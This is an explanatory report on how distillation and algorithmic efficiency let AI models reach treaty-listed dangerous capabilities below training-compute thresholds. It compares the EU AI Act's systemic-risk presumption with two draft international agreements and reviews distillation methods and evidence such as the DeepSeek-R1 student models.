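# How distilled and algorithmically efficient AI models reach listed capability below treaty compute thresholds

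## How a treaty could use a compute list and a capability list together

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way to decide which models it covers, because developers have released thousands of models, most of them harmless, and no inspectorate could test every one in depth. The treaty could use two lists. A compute list would set thresholds for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model, above which a model would be presumed to need scrutiny. A capability list would name the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as providing substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers would then check models above a compute threshold against the capability list to confirm or rebut the presumption.

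No treaty that uses both lists is in force. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, and researchers have drafted several agreements that contain parts of the design. All of them face the same difficulty, which is that developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less training compute, so a model can have a listed capability while staying below every compute threshold.

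### Basic terms

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer's software runs text through the model in short pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. The chips' performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

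Engineers commonly estimate the total with a short formula:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the figure to 2.4 × 10^25. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, only that fraction counts. The estimate covers pre-training, the first large training run on general data. Post-training is all later training of the same model, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, and how much of it should count is disputed.

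The compute line is the amount of training compute at which a treaty's presumption begins. A capability tier is a level of tested ability that the treaty lists and attaches duties to. Evaluators already look for dangerous capabilities that could serve as tiers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, mentions offensive cyber operations, weapons acquisition, deception and AI development among them.

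Distillation and gains in algorithmic efficiency cause the compute list and the capability list to cover different models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's ability in a much smaller training run. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability, and it improves as researchers find better model designs, data and training methods. Either can produce a below-line model, one whose counted training compute is under the treaty's threshold, with abilities that once required far more compute.

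### The precedent of the chemical weapons schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is the obvious precedent for a treaty that works through lists. Its Annex on Chemicals has three schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and sulfur mustard. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, a precursor of sulfur mustard that is also used in dyes and inks. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The duties become lighter from the first schedule to the third. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical,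 pharmaceutical or protective purposes, whereas it must declare a plant's production of a Schedule 3 chemical only when that exceeds 30 tonnes a year.

An AI treaty could not copy this directly, with capability tiers in place of the schedules and FLOP in place of tonnes, because inspectors cannot verify a model's capability the way they verify a chemical. Sarin has a fixed molecular structure, so a laboratory can identify it from a sample, and nobody then needs to ask whether it is poisonous. Thirty tonnes of phosgene is a quantity of the dangerous substance itself, whereas training compute is an input that is gone by the time the model exists and only predicts what the model can do. Two models trained with the same 10^24 FLOP can differ widely in ability if one developer had better data or a stronger teacher model.

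Unlike the toxicity of a chemical, the danger associated with a given amount of compute also changes over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that models trained with 10^24 FLOP when their proposed treaty takes effect will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained with the same compute at the time of writing. They cite the Convention as a precedent for other measures, such as short-notice inspections of suspected violations, but caution that an earlier agreement shows that states can accept a mechanism and does not establish whether it would work for AI. The same caution applies to the schedules.

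The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears in the treaty's schedules. The schedules only guide declarations and routine inspections. A drafter could use the compute list in the same way, to guide where inspectors look first, and use the capability list to define what is dangerous.

### Why a treaty would want both

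A capability list alone would be the more direct rule, because danger comes from what a model can do. In a post on their choice of thresholds, the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, who wrote the draft agreement say that limits would ideally apply to capabilities. They argue against relying on such limits because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when containing a dangerous model may already be impossible. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Tests that begin after such a model is released can inform the next release decision, but they cannot undo the release.

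Compute figures are available earlier than capability results, because a developer plans a training run and reserves the chips in advance. The recitals of the AI Act therefore treat providers as able to know beforehand whether a model will cross the threshold. An authority can then require security measures before training starts. Compute also leaves records that an inspector can compare with the developer's declaration. Pistillo and colleagues point out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, although the industry has no common standard for measuring and reporting total compute. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because large runs need expensive, specialised hardware, and it limits the authority's workload. Pistillo and colleagues cite a count of only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, against more than 200 by 2024.

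The weakness of a compute threshold is that training compute predicts a model's capabilities imperfectly. Scaling laws are empirical regularities that describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as training compute grows. Researchers at MIRI note that this error means little until someone ties it to real-world abilities, and that the laws hold algorithms and data quality fixed while both are improving quickly. Compute is an even weaker guide for specialised models. A model of biological sequences can be hazardous at a far smaller scale than a general chatbot, which is why the Executive Order that President Biden issued in 2023, and President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A treaty with several capability tiers might likewise need several compute thresholds. Pistillo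 and colleagues, who favour compute thresholds, conclude that they should serve as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls a compute threshold a useful pre-screen that cannot stand alone.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can shift a model's results considerably, and that the UK's AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can certify that a system is safe. They also relay researcher Luca Righetti's argument that failing a dangerous-capability test is stronger evidence than passing one. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably can't help someone build a weapon, but one that answers them all may not help either, because laboratory work demands more than answers. On that view, the tests in common use are better at rebutting a presumption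 of danger than at confirming it. To confirm it, Righetti suggests a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with the model's help, which would take far more effort per model. (His example is hypothetical, and any real trial would need a harmless substitute task.) An authority could run such trials for only a handful of models a year, and compute is the best early indicator available for choosing them.

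A complete two-list design has a compute line, a list of capability tiers, a testing procedure that can confirm or rebut the presumption, and a way for the authority to bring models below the line under the treaty.

### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act comes nearest to having all of these. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", and Article 51 determines which models these are (the European Commission's *Article 51* page has the consolidated text as at July 2026). In the wording that RGPD's *Article 51* reproduces, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

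The first of these routes uses compute. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the Commission can amend. The legal test is still capability, and exceeding the threshold only shifts the burden of proof. Under the text of Article 52 in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will, so notification can come before training ends. The provider must from then on assess and mitigate the model's risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* dates these duties from 2 August 2025.

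The provider may contest the presumption. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines from Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk even though its compute exceeds the threshold. It is sensible to put the burden on the provider, which holds the model, the test results and the training records. But the provider then controls the first round of evidence, and if it wants a low score, it has a strong incentive not to test the model's full capabilities. A treaty that copied the procedure would need its own testers to repeat the work.

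For models below the line, the Act relies on designation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some of these models may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The first three, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. These describe what went into the model, and a well-distilled small model would look unremarkable on each. Later criteria are more useful for such a model. They include benchmarks and evaluations of capability, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and the number of its business and end users.

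The Commission must become aware of a model before it can designate it. The duty to notify depends on a model's capabilities, so it also applies to providers of models that have high-impact capabilities but fall below the compute threshold. But a provider can find its compute in a planning document, while it can learn about high-impact capabilities only by testing for them, and below 10^25 FLOP no presumption applies that would prompt it to test.

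The AI Act also differs from a treaty with listed tiers in that its capability bar rises with the frontier. The European Commission describes the Act's target as the most advanced models at a given time, together with others of equivalent impact. A small model that today matches the best system of three years ago is no longer among the most advanced, and it could fall outside the first route for that reason alone. If a treaty lists substantial help with a biological weapon as a tier, the bar has to stay where it is as the frontier advances, because such help does not become less dangerous when newer models can do more, though better defences, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, might justify moving it. Models below the compute threshold are therefore a larger problem for a treaty than for the Act, since the number of developers able to reach a fixed level of capability grows every year.

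### Two draft agreements

The agreement by Scher and colleagues is much stricter than the AI Act and relies far more on compute. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is aimed mainly at models that existed before the agreement. By their count, between 50 and 100 of these had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. A treaty can no longer prevent the use of these models, but it can still prevent large modifications to them. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, provide access to its code and data, and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

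MIRI's compute thresholds are 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in roughly a week and the upper one in two years. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and someone with a small hidden cluster would struggle to reach the upper one. The upper threshold was below the state of the art from the start, since DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from China, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars and calls its thresholds a best guess, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires.

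Compared with the two-list design, this draft has a detailed compute list and almost no capability list. Its upper threshold creates a presumption that the developer cannot rebut. The text directs the parties to assume that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. The treaty's technical body can grant exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, but a developer has no right to prove that a particular large model is harmless. Capability matters only between the two thresholds, where the technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrisome capabilities, which the draft does not list. Below 10^22 FLOP, there is no oversight of training and no counterpart to designation. Because efficiency gains would undermine this arrangement, the draft also restricts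 the research that produces them.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose at the end of their review, relies much more on testing. It uses a single compute threshold as an "initial filter", but leaves the figure and the method of counting to national AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. In the proposals they reviewed for international agreements, thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings as well as its answers. Development could continue if the institutes were convinced that the risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control was acceptable. If they found it unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that the developer paused.

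This is a fairly pure case of presumption and confirmation, and it improves on the AI Act by having public testers start work before the model is finished. However, it has no list of tiers. The institutes judge "unacceptable risk" case by case, so they can respond to dangers the drafters did not foresee, but two institutes can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The proposal allows the institutes to build other metrics into the threshold, which is the only way it could cover a capable model trained with little compute. Otherwise, models below the compute threshold face no mandatory audits. Of the three texts, only the AI Act has a formal route for covering such models, and that route relies on a standard that changes over time.

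### The two errors

A compute threshold can cover a large model that has no listed capability, or miss a small model that has one. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Pistillo and colleagues cite, expect any well-specified rule with a compute threshold to make both errors soon after it takes effect.

The first error wastes money and time, but it tends to be corrected, because the provider of the harmless model wants to be free of the duties and has the evidence to argue for it. Nobody has a comparable interest in correcting the second. The provider of a capable model below the line gains nothing by drawing attention to it and may not know what it can do, while the authority's testers are busy with models above the line. Lowering the line would catch some of these models, but it would also add many more harmless ones to the testing queue.

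Distillation and better algorithms produce the second error more and more often. Ansari notes that developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when the model runs, for instance by having it reason longer or attempt a problem many times. Ansari suggests this might cut the training a capability needs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. As such models accumulate, the group of models above the compute threshold and the group in a listed capability tier overlap less. This report calls that mismatch drift, and it appears in the lower left cell of the table.

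| | In a listed capability tier | Not in a listed tier |
|---|---|---|
| **Training compute above the line** | Correct: the presumption applies, testing confirms it, and the tier's duties follow | First error, a false alarm: the presumption applies until the provider rebuts it |
| **Training compute below the line** | Second error, a missed model, and the one at issue: no presumption applies, and the model escapes the tier's duties unless someone finds and tests it | Correct: the model needs no scrutiny and receives none |

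## Judging how much capability distillation passes to a smaller model

The number of dangerous models that a compute threshold misses depends partly on how much of a strong "teacher" model's ability a small "student" model can acquire. On current evidence, distillation can cut the student's training compute several-fold if a developer wants nearly the full range of the teacher's abilities, and sometimes a hundredfold or more if the developer wants only one skill. Both figures are rough and depend on the method, since engineers use "distillation" for several ways of training one model on another's outputs.

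### Training on the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the technique its name. They wanted to replace models that were too large and slow to serve many users with smaller ones that behaved in the same way. Their method relies on the fact that a model does more than pick an answer. It gives a score to every possible answer, which for a language model means every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

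probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens have more influence on training.

Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", and the model has to predict the last word. The table gives invented scores for three candidate words.

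| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 3 | Student's score | Student's probability, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% | 3 | 57.6% |
| mug | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 21.2% |
| boot | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% | 0 | 21.2% |

In ordinary training, the target is 100% for "cup" and zero for everything else, so training raises the student's score for "cup" and lowers its scores for "mug" and "boot" by equal amounts. Training on the teacher's probabilities at T = 3 instead raises the scores for both "cup" and "mug" and lowers only the score for "boot". The student learns from one sentence that people also pour tea into mugs, while a model trained the ordinary way needs other sentences to learn this, and processing them takes more compute.

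Developers often combine the two targets in a single loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − λ) × H(text, student) + λ × T² × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, where p_i is the target probability and q_i the student's. In the example, H(teacher, student) is 0.89, and it would fall to 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the real text, and Hinton and his co-authors generally got their best results when the teacher counted for much more. A higher temperature scales down the teacher's influence on each training step by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² roughly cancels this.

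"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (Hinton et al., 2015) tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a setting that made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. A developer who removes dangerous topics from the training data therefore cannot assume that the smaller model has no ability in them. However, a digit recogniser is very different from a language model, and this result required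 access to the large network's probabilities.

### Training on generated text

A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can still collect its answers and train the student on them with the ordinary next-token loss, as with text from the web. Each token provides only one target, so the student learns less from it than from a full set of probabilities. But reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so the student can train on the intermediate steps as well as the result.

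Some researchers reserve "distillation" for training on the teacher model's output probabilities, and exclude training on text the teacher generates. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the wider use of the term inaccurate. A treaty would still need the wider definition, because training on text requires the least access to the teacher and has produced some of the strongest small reasoning models.

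A developer can also train a model on another model's output without intending to. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on DeepSeek-V3. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have gained knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add the answers on purpose. A treaty that counted any training on machine-written text as distillation would therefore cover V3, and probably most models trained on recent web pages.

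### Grading the student's own answers

A student trained on a teacher's text has only practiced continuing sentences the teacher wrote. When it writes alone, it sometimes makes a mistake the teacher would not make, and must then continue from a point that never came up in training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, relate this to an older result about imitation. In the worst case, a small error rate ε leads to a total error over n steps that grows in proportion to ε × n², so doubling the length of an answer can quadruple the total error.

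On-policy distillation has the student practise on its own writing. The student answers a question, and the teacher then processes that answer and produces its own probabilities for each token, given everything the student had written up to that point. In one common version, training uses the ratio

r = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

for each token the student chose. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 10%, r is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. A positive r makes it more likely. The updated student then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

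*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tests this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a teacher and student of the same size. The teacher, which had trained on such problems, solved 20.5% of the test set, and the student solved 14.4% before distillation. After distillation, the student did better than the teacher, and training on the student's own answers worked better than training on a fixed set. Testers should therefore not assume that a student is always weaker than its teacher. In more recent work that Song and Zheng survey, students of the same size as their teacher also beat it in some settings, but a smaller student remained weaker than its teacher.

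One weakness of the method is that the teacher must continue from text it would never have written. Song and Zheng cite mathematics experiments in which the teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part of the answer grew longer. Some newer methods therefore start with short student answers and lengthen them during training. One of these trained an 8-billion-parameter model in 53 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, compared with 148 hours for the full procedure, and came within half a percentage point of that procedure's accuracy. Even at peak speed, eight A100s can perform only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in 53 hours, roughly one two-hundredth of the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

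The methods differ in the access to the teacher that they require.

| Method | What the student trains on | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probabilities for every possible next token of an existing text | The teacher's weights, or a service that returns full probabilities |
| Training on generated text | Answers and reasoning that the teacher wrote | Outputs only |
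| On-policy, token by token | The teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote | The teacher's weights, or a service that returns probabilities for text a user supplies |
| On-policy, whole answers | Grades for the student's answers, from criteria or a judge built out of the teacher's answers | Outputs only |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can use all four. If a commercial model returns only text, a developer can still use the two that need only outputs. Matching probabilities is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher. Self-distillation does not need a stronger teacher. The developer gives a copy of the student the worked solution to a problem, or feedback on an attempt. The copy's better-informed predictions are then used to train the student, which has to answer without that help.

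### Why a student learns more from each FLOP

A student and an ordinary model of the same size perform the same arithmetic for each training token, so any saving must come from learning more per token. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single correct answer and makes the training signal vary less between examples, so the student can learn from fewer examples and take larger steps. In their test, a speech recogniser trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly when it used all the data, and 44.5% when it used only 3%. Trained on that same 3% with targets from a model that had seen all the data, it reached 57.0%.

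Researchers still disagree about why distillation works so well. One explanation is that the teacher's probabilities give the student extra information. Some researchers think the teacher mainly keeps the student from memorising individual examples, and others think it removes noise from the training data.

A student trained on generated reasoning also avoids the computation needed to find solutions. R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Each of its 10,400 training steps used 512 attempts, for a total of about 5.3 million, and a single attempt could be tens of thousands of tokens long. The R1 students trained on 800,000 finished examples, so their developer did not have to repeat the millions of attempts behind them.

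DistilBERT, an early small language model, is a popular example of how much distillation can save. Epoch AI reports, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, that DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. The 3% excludes the training of BERT itself, which DistilBERT required, so whether distillation saves any compute depends on whether the teacher's training is counted.

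### When distillation beats ordinary training

The most careful measurements of how much capability distillation passes to a smaller model are in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford. Earlier, several companies had found that distillation during pre-training improved their models, but another group had found that it made models worse. The Apple and Oxford team trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They varied the student's size, the teacher's size and the amount of text separately to distinguish their effects.

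The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which worked best in this setting. The researchers measured each model's error in predicting text it had not seen, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's error to within about 1% from the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's error, so a small teacher that trained for a long time can be as useful as a large one with the same error.

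The total cost of making a student has three parts. In a simplified version of the study's formula, it is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of student and teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on and D_T the number the teacher trained on. The terms are the student's training, the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's text, and the teacher's original training. Take a student with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 7 billion parameters that trained on 140 billion. The student's training costs 6 × 10^20 FLOP, the teacher's probabilities 1.4 × 10^21, and the teacher's training 5.9 × 10^21. The student's own run is less than a tenth of the total.

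When Busbridge and colleagues left out the compute used to train the teacher, distillation gave a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, but only up to a certain budget. Above that budget, which is higher for larger students, ordinary training did as well, and with enough text it could do better. When they included the teacher's training compute, ordinary training always gave the better model. They conclude that distillation makes sense if a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and that someone who wants a single model and has no teacher should train it directly.

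For a treaty, this means that distillation lets a developer use compute that someone else has already spent, without reducing the total compute behind a capability. Every developer who can download a strong open-weight model, or buy access to a commercial one, already has a teacher. Distillation also helps most when the student's compute budget is small, as it is for a developer trying to stay below a compute threshold. But the study gives no reason to think that distillation improves the best performance a small model can reach, because ordinary training, given enough compute and data, produces a model of the same size that predicts text at least as well.

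Past a certain point, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can no longer imitate it well. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues show that it depends not only on the models' relative size but also on how much the student can learn, including how long it trains. A new frontier model will therefore not necessarily improve every small model distilled from it.

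The study's results do not translate directly into capability tiers. It measured error in predicting web text, which is only loosely related to what a model can do, and its models were far smaller than today's frontier models. It also did not examine training on generated reasoning, which has produced larger gains on difficult tasks.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek published the clearest results on generated reasoning. Guo and colleagues collected 800,000 examples written with R1 and used them to fine-tune several existing open-weight models, including four sizes of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They did nothing else to the students. The table shows the scores of R1, the four Qwen students and two leading commercial models of 2024.

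| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
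| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 38.9% |

How much capability a student keeps depends on the subject. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH-500, but its 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter student kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept about 19%. The smallest student also beat GPT-4o in both mathematics tests but scored clearly lower in science and programming. The comparison slightly favors the students, because neither commercial model was trained in long reasoning.

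The 32-billion-parameter student needs far less memory than R1 but nearly as much arithmetic per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while the student uses all 32 billion. The training compute for these students, including the pre-training of the Qwen models they started from, has to be calculated separately.

Guo and colleagues then tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. They trained the base version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled student on all three. DeepSeek ran both sides of this comparison, and a better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the difference, but the 25-point gap on AIME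 is large.

For still smaller models, direct reinforcement learning did worse. In early experiments, it did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on AIME problems, because the model began to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3%, while the distilled student of the same size reached 55.5%. A small model can thus learn by imitation a way of reasoning that it could not discover in its own training, so an authority cannot conclude that no small model can reach a tier just because attempts to train one directly have failed.

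These results are from early 2025, and methods have changed since then. Alibaba trained the smaller models of its next generation, Qwen3, first on a teacher's text and then on-policy. Several studies in Song and Zheng's 2026 survey report further gains from combining distillation with reinforcement learning. The R1 scores are best read as what a simple method achieved with the teacher of that time.

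### What students lose and what they still need

Student models tend to lose breadth and factual knowledge before they lose skill at a practised task. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. In the R1 table, too, science scores fell faster than MATH-500 scores as the students got smaller. This is probably because a general problem-solving method takes up less of a model's capacity than a large store of facts. Training can also shift ability from one area to another. Song and Zheng describe a study of models made smaller by removing parts of the network, in which distillation improved competition mathematics while the models became worse at following instructions.

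Benchmark scores can exaggerate what a student has acquired. If developers choose distillation examples that resemble well-known tests, the student will do better on those tests than on real tasks. Gudibande and colleagues, cited by Song and Zheng, also warned in 2023 that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still lack its underlying competence. At the time, this was a good reason to doubt claims that inexpensive imitations had matched commercial models. It is a weaker reason now, because the R1 students did well on problems with definite right answers, where imitating the teacher's style does not raise the score. The warning still applies to any test in which people judge how convincing an answer is. An authority should therefore rely on tasks that are new to the model and have checkable results.

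A student also needs a good base model. Epoch estimates that the 800,000 R1 examples came to around 4 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, more than 3,000 times as many. Four billion tokens can teach a model that already knows biology or programming to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning, but they are too few to teach it those subjects from scratch. According to Epoch's article with Google DeepMind staff, reasoning training in general also yields a lot per FLOP only once a strong pre-trained model exists. Some of the capability that seems to come from the teacher was therefore already present in the Qwen models, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not separate the teacher's contribution from the base model's. The supply of strong open-weight base models matters as much for a treaty as the supply of teachers.

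Epoch cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. This requirement somewhat limits developers who only have access to a teacher's outputs, since they must also build the practice environments and pay for the training. But it also means that a test of a newly distilled student can underestimate the capability it could reach after reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues left reinforcement learning out to show what distillation could do alone, and expected that adding it would improve the students substantially. One of the 2026 studies in Song and Zheng's survey found that on-policy distillation raised accuracy only a little at first, but gave the model a larger advantage after later reinforcement learning. If the student has open weights, anyone can do this further training,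 so testers would have to try some themselves before ruling out a capability tier.

### The size of the saving

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The author calls this a weak guess, and it rests on three comparisons that each have obvious gaps.

The models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than other models with the same GPQA Diamond score, and several orders of magnitude less for the same MATH score. Epoch distrusts figures that differ so much between tests, so it looked for models that had kept about 95% of the original performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of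 its training, so Epoch treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch infers from the speed of OpenAI's mini models that they have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models fall further behind on some benchmarks.

Olmo 3 used fewer training tokens and the mini models had fewer parameters, and Epoch is unsure how to convert either reduction into compute. Since training compute is roughly proportional to both, a sixth of either means about a sixth of the compute if the other stays the same. In practice, developers who reduce one often increase the other, which would make the saving smaller. The preference votes are also weak evidence about hazardous tasks, because most everyday questions are easy enough for both models. I would therefore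 trust only the order of magnitude. Epoch would also be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

### Why the saving on a single hazard matters more

A capability tier concerns one hazard, so the broad estimate should not be used to decide whether a model below the compute threshold can reach it. To help someone build a biological weapon, a model needs some biology and the ability to plan and correct laboratory work, but it does not need to write good French or understand tax law. A developer who wants only the hazardous ability can devote all of a small model's capacity to it, and a developer of a legitimate specialist model may do the same by accident.

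Suppose a hazardous ability first appears in a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP. If distillation cuts the compute needed for the same broad abilities by a factor of five, a student model needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^24 FLOP still covers it. But if distillation cuts the compute needed for the hazardous skill alone by a factor of 100, a specialised student needs only 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Lowering the threshold by a factor of five, to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would still not cover the specialised student.

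Nobody has published a measured saving for a listed hazard, and results from the available tests are mixed. GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, is closer to the knowledge behind a biological weapon than competition mathematics is, and the saving on it was only several-fold. This is only mildly reassuring, because a student with a search tool can look up facts it lacks, which a test without tools would miss. A student also needs to reach only the score that a tier requires, which can be well below its teacher's. The 7-billion-parameter R1 student lost nearly a third of its teacher's GPQA Diamond score and still came within a point of GPT-4o, a leading model released only eight months earlier. If a tier's required score stays fixed while teachers improve, students can lose more and more of their teachers' knowledge and still reach it.

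The treaty's technical body would therefore need to estimate the saving from distillation separately for each tier. It could do this by distilling small models on a harmless task with similar demands, such as planning and troubleshooting ordinary laboratory work, and finding the smallest student that still performs at the level the tier describes.

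## Counting the training compute of a distilled model

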